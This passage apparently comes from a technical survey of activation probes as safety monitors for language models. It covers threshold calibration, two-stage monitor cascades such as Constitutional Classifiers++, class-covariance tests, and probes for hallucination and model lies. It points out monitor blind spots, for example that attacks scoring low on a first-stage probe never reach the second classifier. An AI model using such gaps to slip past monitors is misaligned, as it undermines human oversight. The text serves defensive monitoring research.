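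One way to set the threshold is to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores and place the threshold z standard deviations above the mean. This is risky because it assumes the scores are still Gaussian far out in the tail. If they instead follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, a threshold meant to give a 1% FPR gives 1.5%, and one meant to give 0.1% gives 0.52%.

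Setting the threshold by ranking held-out benign scores avoids the Gaussian assumption, but the obvious version of this method is also unreliable. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets and set a threshold for each so that at most 5% of its benign examples scored above it. The true FPR was above 5% in about half the datasets.

They therefore add a safety margin. Suppose the operator has n benign scores that played no part in fitting w, wants an FPR of at most α, and accepts a probability ε of exceeding it. The threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is the smallest rank for which

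Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n−j) ≤ ε, summed over j from k to n.

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The sum is the probability that at least k of the n scores fall below the true cutoff for an FPR of α. If that happens, the k-th score is too low to serve as the threshold.

Even the highest benign score is a safe threshold only if (1 − α)^n ≤ ε, so the operator needs at least log ε / log(1 − α) benign examples. For 95% confidence, that is 299 examples for a 1% FPR and 2,995 for 0.1%. A threshold set with the minimum number of examples is very cautious. With 299, the expected FPR is only 0.33%, and at that rate the probe with spreads of 1 and 3 would catch 41% of positives, compared with 46% at 1%. More examples bring the expected FPR closer to 1%. It is 0.5% with 1,000 examples, where four benign scores can exceed the threshold, and 0.84% with 10,000, where 83 can.

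The guarantee holds only if future benign requests come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, so it fails if the inputs change or the held-out mix of benign texts is unrepresentative. In Llorente-Saguer's test of ShieldGemma, a separate 9-billion-parameter safety classifier, the detection rate depended heavily on which benign prompts were used to set the threshold. With the threshold set at 1% FPR on ordinary Alpaca prompts, ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts, depending on their source, but it caught only 15% to 31% with the threshold set at 1% FPR on the harmless but alarming XSTest prompts. With both benign sets combined, its AUROC was 0.939 and its TPR at 1% FPR was 0.304, well below the 0.45 that this AUROC would imply if both classes were Gaussian with equal spread.

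A mixture of easy and difficult benign texts can widen the benign distribution or give it a heavy upper tail, and either raises the threshold. Kramár and colleagues therefore track false positives separately for several kinds of benign input, including short prompts that are easy to mistake for attacks and random long-context traffic. A single overall rate could hide frequent false positives for a small group of users, such as biologists asking about pathogens.

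### Rare positives and precision

A low FPR does not guarantee that most alarms are genuine. The share of alarms that are genuine is the precision,

precision = π1 TPR / (π1 TPR + π0 FPR),

where π1 and π0 are the shares of harmful and benign requests. The table gives the precision of the probe with a benign standard deviation of 1 and a harmful one of 3, which catches 46% of positives at 1% FPR and 36% at 0.1%.

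| Share of harmful requests | Precision at 1% FPR | Precision at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 32% | 78% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.4% | 26% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 3.5% |

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a probe that detects every harmful request has a precision of only 9% at 1% FPR. Lowering the FPR therefore helps more than raising the TPR, unless the TPR falls sharply too. For the probe with equal spreads of 2.24, lowering the FPR from 1% to 0.1% cuts the TPR from 7.6% to 1.4%, so precision rises only from 0.8% to 1.4%.

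### Probes as the first stage of a monitor

With such low precision, refusing every request a probe flags would be unacceptable in many settings. The alternative is to use the probe to select which requests to check with a classifier that uses more compute.

Cunningham and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in 2025, using probes to detect prompts seeking information about biological weapons. Their harmful test set had about 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous questions and 2,500 successful attacks by people hired to break earlier safeguards. The harmless set included many borderline prompts, so they expected more false positives than in ordinary traffic.

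The probe that used a moving average of token scores had a log-space AUROC between those of separate classifiers that cost about 2% and 9% as much to run as the main model. Retraining the main model's last layer as a classifier worked better, performing about as well as a separate classifier that cost 25% as much. The published costs for both methods are only illustrative, for commercial reasons.

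They calculated the cost of a two-stage monitor as

cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2,

where f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. The formula leaves out harmful prompts because they assumed that these are a negligible share of traffic. With their illustrative cost of 0.1% for the probe and a second stage as expensive as the main model, passing on 5% of harmless prompts costs 5.1% of the main model's computation. Using a probe or the retrained layer as the first stage cut the cost of the monitor by more than a factor of ten without much loss of performance. Some two-stage monitors even did slightly better than the expensive classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues think the reason is that the two stages made different mistakes, so the first stage removed more false positives than true ones.

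The evaluation did not include attacks designed to fool the probes. This gap matters because the second classifier never checks an attack that gets a low probe score.

The 2026 system in "Constitutional Classifiers++" uses a linear probe on activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its first stage. When the probe forwards a request, a separate classifier also scores it, and the final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe forwarded about 5.5% of requests and the full system flagged 0.05%. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, so 0.05% is not exactly a false positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues also had people attack the system, and about 1,700 hours of attempts produced one serious vulnerability. In an earlier comparison with thresholds set on WildChat, a similar probe flagged more benign scientific requests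 than the separate classifiers.

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe's score and send a request to a language model only if its score falls between them. Moving the thresholds apart sends more requests to the language model, which improves the checking but costs more.

Unequal spread affects a first stage differently from a final decision, because a first stage can run at a higher false positive rate (FPR). At 5.5% FPR, the LDA direction in the two-coordinate example catches 62% of positives and Σ0⁻¹δ catches 71%, so the gap is 9 percentage points instead of 28. A wide harmful class is still a problem. The probe with spreads of 1 and 3 scores 45% of harmful requests below the threshold for 5.5% FPR, so the second classifier never checks them.

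## Do class spreads differ in real models

Whether two classes have equal covariance depends on the texts as well as the model. The same model's activations can have nearly equal spreads in the two classes on one dataset and very different spreads on another, so a probe builder has to check each dataset separately. Published comparisons of class covariances in language models appear to be rare, and the few that exist have conflicting results.

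### Comparing the spread of the scores

The simplest check is to score held-out texts and divide the standard deviation of the positive scores by that of the negative scores. Training texts are unsuitable because a probe with more dimensions than training texts can give all those in a class nearly the same score. With 100 Gaussian scores per class, the 95% interval for the ratio extends about 20% either way, which is precise enough to detect a doubling of the spread but not a 10% difference.

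Two classes can have equal spread along the probe's direction but different covariances. In the earlier example with class variances of (1, 9) and (9, 1), scores along the LDA direction have a variance of 10 in both classes, so the ratio is exactly 1. But a different direction detects nearly twice as many positives at 1% FPR.

### Comparing the covariance matrices

A covariance matrix has perpendicular principal axes, called eigenvectors, and a variance along each axis, called an eigenvalue. Two matrices are equal only if both the eigenvalues and the eigenvectors match. In the example above, both classes have eigenvalues 9 and 1, but the long axis of one cloud is the short axis of the other.

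A fuller comparison uses the ratio of the two classes' variances, wᵀΣ1w / wᵀΣ0w, in every direction w. The largest and smallest ratios are the extreme eigenvalues of Σ0⁻¹Σ1, and both equal 1 when the covariances are equal. However, estimates of these ratios are noisy. With 100 texts per class and only 50 dimensions, random matrix theory predicts estimated ratios from about 0.07 to 14 even if the true covariances are identical.

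The classical significance test is Box's M test, which compares determinants:

M = (n₀ + n₁ − 2) log|S| − (n₀ − 1) log|S₀| − (n₁ − 1) log|S₁|,

where S is the pooled covariance weighted by sample counts. Under equal covariances and Gaussian classes, M approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with d(d + 1)/2 degrees of freedom. If a class has no more texts than dimensions, its determinant is zero and its logarithm is undefined, which rules the test out for most sets of raw activations. Keeping only the first few dozen principal components makes it usable, but then it says nothing about the low-variance directions that LDA weights heavily.

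Box's M is also sensitive to the shape of the distributions. In one dimension and with large samples, a test at the 5% level wrongly rejects equal variances about a third of the time when both classes follow the same Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom. With flat distributions, the test rejects too rarely and can miss real differences. If the excess kurtosis is −1.1 (a Gaussian has 0 and a uniform distribution −1.2), it rejects only about 0.4% of the time when the variances are equal.

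A permutation test avoids the Gaussian assumption. It shuffles the class labels many times and checks whether the real labels give a larger covariance difference than the shuffled ones. The builder should first subtract each class's mean from its activations, because each shuffled group mixes the two classes and the gap between their means would otherwise add to its covariance.

### Checking whether a curved boundary helps

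The most relevant check for someone who only needs a detector is whether a quadratic rule beats a linear one on held-out texts. One version that takes little compute is a logistic regression that predicts the class from the probe's score s and s². If the scores within each class are Gaussian, with standard deviations σ0 and σ1, the true coefficient of s² is ½(1/σ0² − 1/σ1²), which is zero when the spreads are equal.

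If a quadratic rule does no better than a linear one, that is only weak evidence that the classes have equal spread. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the quadratic rule was only 0.3 percentage points better than the best single cut, even though the positives' standard deviation had been doubled. In many dimensions, errors in estimating two covariance matrices can cancel a real advantage. A gain isn't conclusive evidence of unequal spread either, because a curved boundary can also do better when a class is made of several separate clusters, even if the overall covariances are equal.

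### Hallucination probes on paired answers

The most detailed relevant study is *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* by Lee, Seo and Lim (2026). They used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with TruthfulQA (4,135 examples), the dialogue part of HaluEval (20,000) and FaithDial (5,848). Each factual answer was paired with a hallucinated answer that shared its context. For each of the nine combinations of model and dataset, they probed the last token's activation at the best layer and tested the probes by five-fold cross-validation. The table gives the average AUROC over the nine combinations.

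| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Projection onto δ | 0.834 |
| Projection onto δ and four other directions | 0.891 |
| LDA with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 0.952 |
| Small neural network | 0.952 |
| Logistic regression after removing δ | 0.499 |

The column headed "Fisher" in one of Lee and colleagues' tables contains the plain projection onto δ, with no covariance correction. Shrinkage LDA, which makes that correction, closes 73% of the gap between δ and penalised logistic regression. Lee and colleagues attribute this part of the gap to the difficulty of estimating the covariance. A more direct reading is that it comes from δ ignoring covariance altogether.

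The correction still needs regularisation. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction before fitting the penalised logistic regression lowered its AUROC from 0.952 to 0.790. After rescaling, the penalty no longer suppresses the noisy low-variance directions.

The neural network had one hidden layer of 256 units, and its AUROC was within 0.002 of that of penalised logistic regression in all nine combinations. Averaging the probabilities from logistic probes at five layers gave an AUROC of 0.954, only 0.002 above the best single layer. In a larger test of 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, the best single-layer probes had AUROCs from 0.865 to 0.979, and larger models generally did better. Answer length alone gave AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.61 on the three datasets, so the probes were not simply detecting longer answers.

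Lee and colleagues conclude that the signal is a difference in means, not in covariance. Their direct evidence is that the 20 largest eigenvalues of the two classes' covariance matrices correlate at 0.964 in Qwen, 0.980 in Llama and 0.982 in Mistral. They report these correlations only for TruthfulQA.

### Similar eigenvalues are not equal covariances

A high correlation between two lists of eigenvalues is almost guaranteed, because both lists are sorted from largest to smallest. If the k-th eigenvalue were 1/k in one class and 1/k² in the other, the top 20 would correlate at 0.96, although the twentieth eigenvalues would differ by a factor of 20. The correlation also does not depend on overall scale, so it would be exactly 1 if one class had four times the other's variance in every direction. It does not compare the eigenvectors either, so the two classes could vary most along entirely different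 directions.

The AUROC of 0.499 after removing δ is no evidence of equal covariance. Once the two training means coincide, the best-fitting logistic regression weights are exactly zero, so the AUROC would be about 0.5 even if the hallucinated answers were ten times as spread out as the factual ones.

The neural network is better evidence because it could have learned a curved boundary, but it did no better than the linear probe. Any difference in spread between the classes was therefore either too small to help or too hard to learn from a few thousand examples in about 4,000 dimensions. This supports using a linear probe on these datasets, whether or not the covariances are equal.

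Lee and colleagues also tested for normality and rejected it for both classes in all nine combinations. With thousands of examples, such a test rejects normality even when the departures are trivial, but some of these were substantial, with excess kurtosis ranging from −1.1 to 0.2. One way to get −1.1 is to mix two equally large Gaussian groups whose means are 3.4 standard deviations apart. The mean and covariance of such a class do not fully describe its structure.

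The paired design may have made the spreads more similar. If each activation is the sum of a part that depends on the question and a part that depends on the answer, both classes share the variance of the first part. For example, suppose the questions contribute a variance of 10, factual answers add 1 and hallucinated answers add 4. The totals are 11 and 14, so the standard deviations differ by 13%, whereas those of the answer parts alone differ by a factor of two. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) also pairs a truthful and a hallucinated answer to each prompt. In real use, answers do not come in such pairs. Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to the paired setting, and their probes transferred poorly outside it.

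### Harmful and benign prompts point in different directions

Llorente-Saguer used 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 benign ones from Alpaca, without pairing them. For each of the 12 small models, he measured the angle between the leading principal component of the benign activations and that of the harmful ones. Identical covariances would give an angle of zero with unlimited data. The angle averaged 65 degrees and ranged from 39 degrees in a Llama-3.2 model to 78 in a Qwen3.5 model.

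These angles suggest that the two clouds have different shapes, but sampling error could explain part of them. Suppose the leading component accounts for 9% of the variance and the rest is spread evenly over 1,024 dimensions. Two samples of 100 prompts from the same class would have leading components about 25 degrees apart. If the leading component accounted for 2%, the angle would be about 50 degrees. The angle can also be large when the two largest eigenvalues are nearly equal, because a small change in the data can swap the first and second components. Splitting the benign prompts in half and measuring the angle between the halves' leading components would show how much of the 65 degrees is noise.

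The mean difference still ranked prompts well, perhaps partly because it was nearly perpendicular to the leading benign component. The angle between them averaged 82 degrees, so a score along the mean difference picks up only about 2% of that component's variance. The two classes can differ greatly in spread along their longest axes without much effect on the probe's scores, unless those axes carry nearly all the variance.

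Llorente-Saguer also removed the mean difference and optimised a new direction for AUROC. In the four instruction-tuned models, the new direction had an average AUROC of 0.598 with maximum pooling on raw prompts and 0.780 with the last token of the chat format. Unequal covariance cannot explain these values by itself, because every linear score has an AUROC of 0.5 if the classes are Gaussian with equal means. More likely, 100 prompts per class gave an imprecise estimate of the mean difference, so removing the estimate left some of the true difference in the data. The test set also included prompts from other sources, which had different means.

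### A direct test on topics and hate speech

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, tested directly whether class covariances differ. They took 100 sentences per class, averaged the final-layer activations over tokens and kept 50 principal components. Their measure of the difference is

F = ‖Σ0 − Σ1‖ / (½(‖Σ0‖ + ‖Σ1‖)),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. F is 0 for identical covariances and 1.41 for two covariances of equal size that have no directions in common. They obtained p-values from 1,000 random shuffles of the labels.

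| Pair of classes | F, GPT-OSS-20B | p | F, BERT-large | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.24 | <0.001 | 1.27 | <0.001 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.27 | <0.001 | 1.20 | <0.001 |
| Hate speech and other tweets | 0.42 | 0.025 | 0.49 | 0.130 |

Sampling noise alone can produce an F of up to about 0.8 for Gaussian classes with this many sentences and dimensions. Both pairs of academic topics have an F well above that, so their covariances almost certainly differ. The hate speech values could be mostly noise. That pair is the closest to a typical monitoring task, and both of its classes came from a single collection of tweets about the 2020 US presidential election, which may have kept their spreads similar. The means of the hate speech classes were also barely separated, so a linear probe would not work well on them anyway.

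Many other geometric measurements combine the two classes, so they cannot reveal a difference in spread. For example, *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) reports the ratio of between-class to within-class variance for true and false statements, using a single within-class figure for both.

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, compared models fine-tuned on correct answers with models fine-tuned on incorrect ones. One measure was effective rank, exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of the variance along the i-th principal axis. It is 1 when one axis carries all the variance and d when all d axes carry equal shares. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effective rank fell to 1.06 at layer 2. But Zolfaghari subtracted one common mean from both classes. The covariance of pooled groups is the average covariance within groups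 plus the covariance of the group means (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026). A large enough gap between the class means can therefore bring the effective rank close to 1, whatever the spread of each class.

Some methods estimate a separate covariance for each class. To reduce invented objects in the output of vision-language models, *From Suppression to Repair* (2026) fits a Gaussian with its own shrunken covariance to each of two sets of representations, then maps one onto the other. If the covariances were equal, the map would only add the difference in means, so comparing the full map with that shift would be another way to test whether unequal spread matters.

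### Where unequal spread comes from

Data collection is an obvious cause. Alpaca contains general-purpose instructions on many subjects, while every AdvBench prompt is a direct request for something harmful. The covariance of a class made up of several subtypes is

Σ = Σₖ pₖΣₖ + Σₖ pₖ(μₖ − μ)(μₖ − μ)ᵀ,

where pₖ, μₖ and Σₖ are the share, mean and covariance of subtype k. The second term grows as the subtypes move apart, so adding a new kind of benign text can widen the benign class even if every subtype is compact. Suppose ordinary benign scores have a variance of 1 and borderline requests have the same variance but a mean 3 higher. If borderline requests make up 10% of the benign class, its variance is 1.81.

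The choice of benign texts can also move the benign class closer to the harmful one. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) describes a jailbreak detector based on trends in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, at an intermediate layer of the model. The detector was worse at separating harmful prompts from JailbreakBench's benign prompts than from everyday UltraChat requests. Many of JailbreakBench's benign prompts mention subjects such as drugs or crime.

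Text length can create a difference in spread when the probe averages over tokens. If each token's score has variance σ² and any two tokens in a text have correlation ρ, the average over T tokens has variance

σ²(1 + (T − 1)ρ) / T.

If token scores are independent, their average over 20 tokens has 3.2 times the standard deviation of their average over 200. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.1, the ratio falls to 1.18, because averaging does not remove the part that the scores share. Taking the maximum instead of the average also raises the mean score of longer texts. The largest of 20 independent standard normal scores averages 1.87, and the largest of 200 averages 2.75.

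Researchers often check whether length explains a probe's AUROC, but this does not test whether length affects the spread of its scores. Zolfaghari matched the lengths of correct and incorrect answers and found that the AUROC fell by at most 0.0032. To test the effect on spread, researchers would have to compare the standard deviations of the scores within groups of texts of similar length.

### Affirmative and negated statements

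True and false statements show that subtypes can create structure within a class without making the covariances unequal. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, found that a truth probe trained on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones, such as "The city of Toronto is not in Canada". They modelled the mean activation of a group of statements on a topic as

μ + τg + τph,

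where τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector g is a general truth direction, and h is a second direction along which truth has the opposite sign in negated statements.

The true class then has two centres, μ + g + h and μ + g − h, and the false class has two, μ − g − h and μ − g + h. If a share a of each class is affirmative, polarity adds 4a(1 − a)hhᵀ to both covariances, so they stay equal. The covariances become unequal when the classes contain different shares of negated statements. If half the true statements but only 10% of the false ones are negated, polarity adds |h|² to the variance along h in the true class and 0.36|h|² in the false class.

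The failure on negated statements comes from the mean difference. A difference-in-means probe trained only on affirmative statements points along g + h, up to sign. If g and h are perpendicular, the gap between its mean scores for true and false negated statements is proportional to |g|² − |h|². The probe cannot separate them when g and h are equally long, and it ranks them backwards when h is longer. If both classes contain equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, h cancels out of the mean difference, and a single linear direction works for both types of statement.

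Bürger and colleagues find the two-dimensional subspace of truth and polarity and classify statements within it. Lee and colleagues tried a version without polarity labels, keeping the two directions most useful for predicting hallucination. This version reached an AUROC of 0.910, compared with 0.952 for logistic regression on all dimensions.

In "Beyond Liars' Bench", Moustafa and colleagues tested the two-dimensional approach on lies. They trained probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B using 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of truthful and deceptive answers, and tested them on four kinds of lie from another benchmark. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC at two depths, 20% and 66% of the way through the model's layers.

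| Lie | Logistic regression | Two-dimensional probe | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading the user about itself | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.73 / 0.80 | 0.62 / 0.44 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.41 / 0.61 | 0.44 / 0.50 |
| Wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.64 / 0.32 | 0.62 / 0.31 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.14 / 0.19 |

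The two-dimensional probe's average AUROC was 0.48, compared with 0.47 for logistic regression and 0.41 for the difference in means. It beat logistic regression by at most 0.05 and trailed it by as much as 0.04. Moustafa and colleagues did not test whether these differences were statistically significant. In Gemma-2-27B, the two-dimensional probe was no better than logistic regression on average. A probe with quadratic terms did not consistently help either.

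These results are weak evidence for or against the two-dimensional model, because even the ordinary probes ranked most of these lies poorly or backwards. The main problem was probably that the training lies differed from the test lies. To estimate an upper bound, Moustafa and colleagues asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive, then trained a new logistic probe on the activations from this follow-up question, using half of each test set. The probe averaged 0.93 on the other half, so a linear probe could detect most of these lies when trained on similar ones.

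Training on a mix of subtypes did not solve the problem. Moustafa and colleagues trained logistic probes on fabrications, exaggerations or omissions alone, on all three together, and with no DolusChat data. The best training set varied with the test set and layer, but it was never the full mixture, which had the lowest average at the earlier layer. The mean difference between lies and honest responses may vary with the kind of lie, and these differences may partly cancel when a single direction has to fit them all.

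## Probes with curved boundaries

A curved boundary can catch positives that a flat one misses, but it requires estimating more parameters from the same texts. Full QDA needs a separate covariance matrix for each class, and in 4,096 dimensions each matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Most curved probes therefore restrict the curvature. The table shows how many parameters each rule has to fit in 4,096 dimensions.

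| Rule | Fitted numbers | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 4,097 | One flat surface |
| Diagonal QDA | 16,384 | Curved, with axes along the coordinates |
| Low-rank quadratic, rank 4 | 36,865 | Curved in at most eight directions |
| Neural network, 256 hidden units | 1.05 million | Flat pieces joined together |
| Degree-5 polynomial, rank 64 | 1.05 million | Smooth, with several bends |
| Full QDA | 16.8 million | Any ellipsoid or hyperboloid |

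### The cost of full QDA

Suppose both classes are round clouds with standard deviation 1 in 4,096 dimensions, their means are 3 apart, and the builder knows the means exactly but estimates the covariances from 8,192 texts per class. The best possible AUROC is 0.98, and LDA reaches 0.97. QDA inverts a separate covariance estimate for each class, and the two estimates differ by chance in every direction. The quadratic term should vanish because the true covariances are equal, but these differences give it a standard deviation of about 128. The mean scores of the two classes are only 18 apart, so QDA's AUROC falls to about 0.54.

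With n texts per class, where n is much larger than the number of dimensions d, this noise has a standard deviation of about d/√n. Reducing it to 3, the spread of the ideal linear score within each class, takes about 1.9 million texts per class.

### Separate variances without correlations

Diagonal QDA gives each class its own variance for each coordinate and ignores all correlations. Its score is

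Σⱼ [(xⱼ − μ0ⱼ)² / (2s0ⱼ²) − (xⱼ − μ1ⱼ)² / (2s1ⱼ²) + log(s0ⱼ / s1ⱼ)],

where s0ⱼ and s1ⱼ are the standard deviations of coordinate j in the two classes. In the example above it would reach an AUROC of 0.98. Real activations have correlated coordinates, however, and the sum then counts the same evidence several times. As with the diagonal linear rule, the result also depends on the choice of coordinates.

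Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, tested a version that reduces the double counting. To predict whether a model had answered a multiple-choice question correctly, they took each neuron at each layer and fitted one Gaussian to its activations on correct answers and another to its activations on incorrect ones. They used the log-likelihood ratio as a feature, kept the 100 most informative features, and let a penalised logistic regression weight them instead of adding them up equally.

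These features raised AUROC over raw activations by only 0.0005 to 0.004 in four models when the activations came from the answer token, and most of these gains were within the variation between folds. The gain was 0.07 to 0.10 when activations were averaged over the question and answer. Curvature may not explain the larger gain, because the Gaussian features used the change in each neuron's activation from one layer to the next, while the baseline used the activations themselves.

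### Shrinking toward the pooled covariance

Friedman's regularised discriminant analysis keeps the correlations but pulls each class covariance toward the pooled one:

Σₖ(α) = (1 − α)Sₖ + αS,

where Sₖ is the estimate for class k and S is the pooled estimate. The rule is QDA at α = 0 and LDA at α = 1. A second step then applies the same shrinkage toward a round cloud as for LDA.

Pooling reduces noise, but it also removes real differences in spread. In the one-dimensional example with means 0 and 2 and standard deviations 1 and 3, setting α = 0.5 changes the variances from 1 and 9 to 3 and 7. The error rises from 21.6% with full QDA to 24.4%, close to the 25.0% of the best single cut, so pooling halfway removes most of the benefit of the second cut.

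Zhu and Khalili use a related estimator with a single parameter in WAQS:

Σₖ(λ) = (1 − λ)(Sₖ + S) + λτₖI,

where τₖ is the average variance per dimension in class k. They describe linear and quadratic probes as the two ends of this path, but that is only partly right. No value of λ gives LDA, because Sₖ and S always have equal weight. At λ = 1 each class is a round cloud, and the rule reduces to the difference in means only if τ0 = τ1. Otherwise the boundary is a sphere, and the score depends partly on the length of the activation. Zhu and Khalili report steering results for this estimator but no detection accuracy.

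### Low-rank quadratic probes

Their other probe avoids estimating covariances. It has the form

f(x) = (Uᵀx)·(Vᵀx) + w·x + b,

where U and V each have 4,096 rows and R columns, and R is the rank. Logistic loss fits all the weights together. At rank 1, the probe multiplies two linear scores, u·x and v·x, and adds the product to an ordinary linear probe. Since

(u·x)(v·x) = ¼[((u + v)·x)² − ((u − v)·x)²],

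each product can raise the score at both extremes of one direction and lower it at both extremes of another.

For Gaussian classes, this form is exact if the inverse covariances differ in only a few directions, but it can miss a small difference that extends over many directions. In the earlier example, the classes have equal means in 100 dimensions, and the positives are twice as spread out in each. A rank-1 probe can use only one of these directions and has an AUROC of 0.70, while a rank-16 probe exceeds 0.99.

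Zhu and Khalili trained these probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts. The harmful test prompts came from HarmBench, AdvBench and StrongREJECT, and the harmless ones from Alpaca.

| Probe | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 92.9% | 0.997 |
| Quadratic, rank 1 | 88.9% | 0.992 |
| Quadratic, rank 2 | 91.7% | 0.980 |
| Quadratic, rank 4 | 94.7% | 0.996 |

The rank-4 probe was the most accurate, but the linear probe ranked the prompts best, with an AUROC of 0.997. If its scores were Gaussian with equal spread in both classes, that AUROC would allow an accuracy of about 97%, so the linear probe probably lost more accuracy from a badly placed threshold than from its flat boundary. The comparison doesn't include performance at a low false positive rate.

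The quadratic form helped more with steering. On TruthfulQA with Llama-2-7B, steering with a rank-1 quadratic probe scored 20.4% on a combined measure of truthfulness and informativeness, compared with 13.3% for a linear probe. When Zhu and Khalili replaced the quadratic probe's varying direction with its average over the training activations, the score fell to 13.5%, so the gain came from adapting the direction to each activation.

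### Adding terms one at a time

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extend the idea to higher powers. Their truncated polynomial classifier scores an activation by

b + w·x + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·x)ᵏ,

where k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. Each term raises a linear score to a power. A general degree-5 polynomial in Gemma-3-27B's 5,376 dimensions would have more than 10¹⁸ weights, whereas this form has 1.4 million.

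They first fit an ordinary linear probe and freeze it. They then fit the quadratic term to reduce the log loss of the combined score, freeze that, and continue with the cubic term. Stopping after any term gives a usable classifier, which is exactly the original linear probe if only the first term is used. Training all the terms together did not reliably produce a classifier that could be cut short in this way.

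An operator can therefore use extra computation only on difficult requests. After each term, the score gives a probability that the request is harmful. If this probability is below τ or above 1 − τ, the classifier returns its decision. Otherwise, it computes the next term. With suitable values of τ, this cascade often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per request than the linear probe.

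The cascade cannot correct a confident mistake by the linear probe, which is a problem when the harmful class is widely spread. In the one-dimensional example, the fitted logistic probability is below 20% for scores below about −2.2, so with τ = 0.2 the cascade would pass every request in that range as harmless. That includes about 8% of harmful requests, most of the 9% that the second cut would have caught.

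Oldfield and colleagues trained their probes on WildGuardMix, which has 86,800 training prompts and 1,725 test prompts, many of them written to evade safeguards. They compared the polynomial with a linear probe, a quadratic probe whose score is the squared length of Ax for a trained matrix A, and a neural network with about as many parameters as the polynomial. The table gives F1 on the test prompts, averaged over five training runs. The last two columns give the polynomial's gain over the linear probe, first on validation prompts taken from the training set and then on the test prompts.

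| Model | Linear | Quadratic | Neural network | Polynomial | Gain, validation | Gain, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 | 1.85 | 0.04 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 | 0.76 | 1.35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 | 2.08 | 1.24 |

The polynomial's F1 was at most 1.35 points higher than the linear probe's and at most 0.71 points higher than the neural network's. With this many test prompts, each F1 has a sampling error of roughly one point, but the error in the difference between two probes tested on the same prompts is smaller. The variation across the five runs comes from training and doesn't include this sampling error. The gains were larger for some kinds of harm. In Gemma, the polynomial was almost 10 points more accurate than the linear probe on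 prompts about individuals' private information and on prompts about stereotypes and discrimination.

Results on other datasets favour the polynomial more clearly. On ToxicChat, the polynomial trained on WildGuardMix caught 82.2% of toxic prompts and falsely flagged 8.0% of the others, while the linear probe caught 78.7% and falsely flagged 12.5%. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the polynomial caught 90.0% and the linear probe 85.4%, with nearly the same false positive rate, about 32%. All these false positive rates are far too high for a monitor that acts on every flag, partly because the datasets define harm differently.

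Oldfield and colleagues did not test small training sets, which they expect to require stronger regularisation. They found that rank-1 terms did not reliably improve on the linear probe, which agrees with Zhu and Khalili's rank-1 result.

### Small neural networks and angles

The neural network in that comparison has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes a linear score and replaces negative values with zero, and the output is a weighted sum of the results. The boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at angles, and more units allow more pieces. A network can fit shapes that a quadratic cannot, such as several separate clusters of harmful requests. But on Oldfield and colleagues' test prompts, it scored between 0.05 points lower and 1.16 points higher than the linear probe, and on the paired hallucination data it did no better than a penalised linear probe.

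A boundary can also be curved without extra weights. In his study of 12 small models, Llorente-Saguer trained a direction w and scored each prompt by the angle between its activation and w. The boundary is a cone, and the score ignores the activation's length. In layers 2 to 20 of the Qwen2.5 models, the linear probes' AUROC fell below 0.80, while the angle's AUROC stayed above 0.95.

At the layer chosen for each model, the angle performed worse than the linear direction optimised for AUROC. The angle averaged an AUROC of 0.962 and a TPR of 61% at 1% FPR, compared with 0.982 and 80% for the linear direction. Llorente-Saguer chose the layers by how well the mean-difference probe performed, which favours linear scores. Even so, changing the layer alone made a linear probe work well in the models where it had failed.

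### Modelling only the benign class

A one-class rule needs no harmful examples for fitting. It describes the benign activations and flags anything far from them. The standard score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the benign mean,

D²(x) = (x − μ0)ᵀ Σ0⁻¹ (x − μ0),

and the boundary is an ellipsoid around the benign class.

Thresholding D² is close to optimal when harmful activations are spread so widely that their density is nearly constant around the benign class, because the log-likelihood ratio then depends almost entirely on the benign density. It is also an option when the builder has no harmful examples or expects future attacks to be unlike the known ones.

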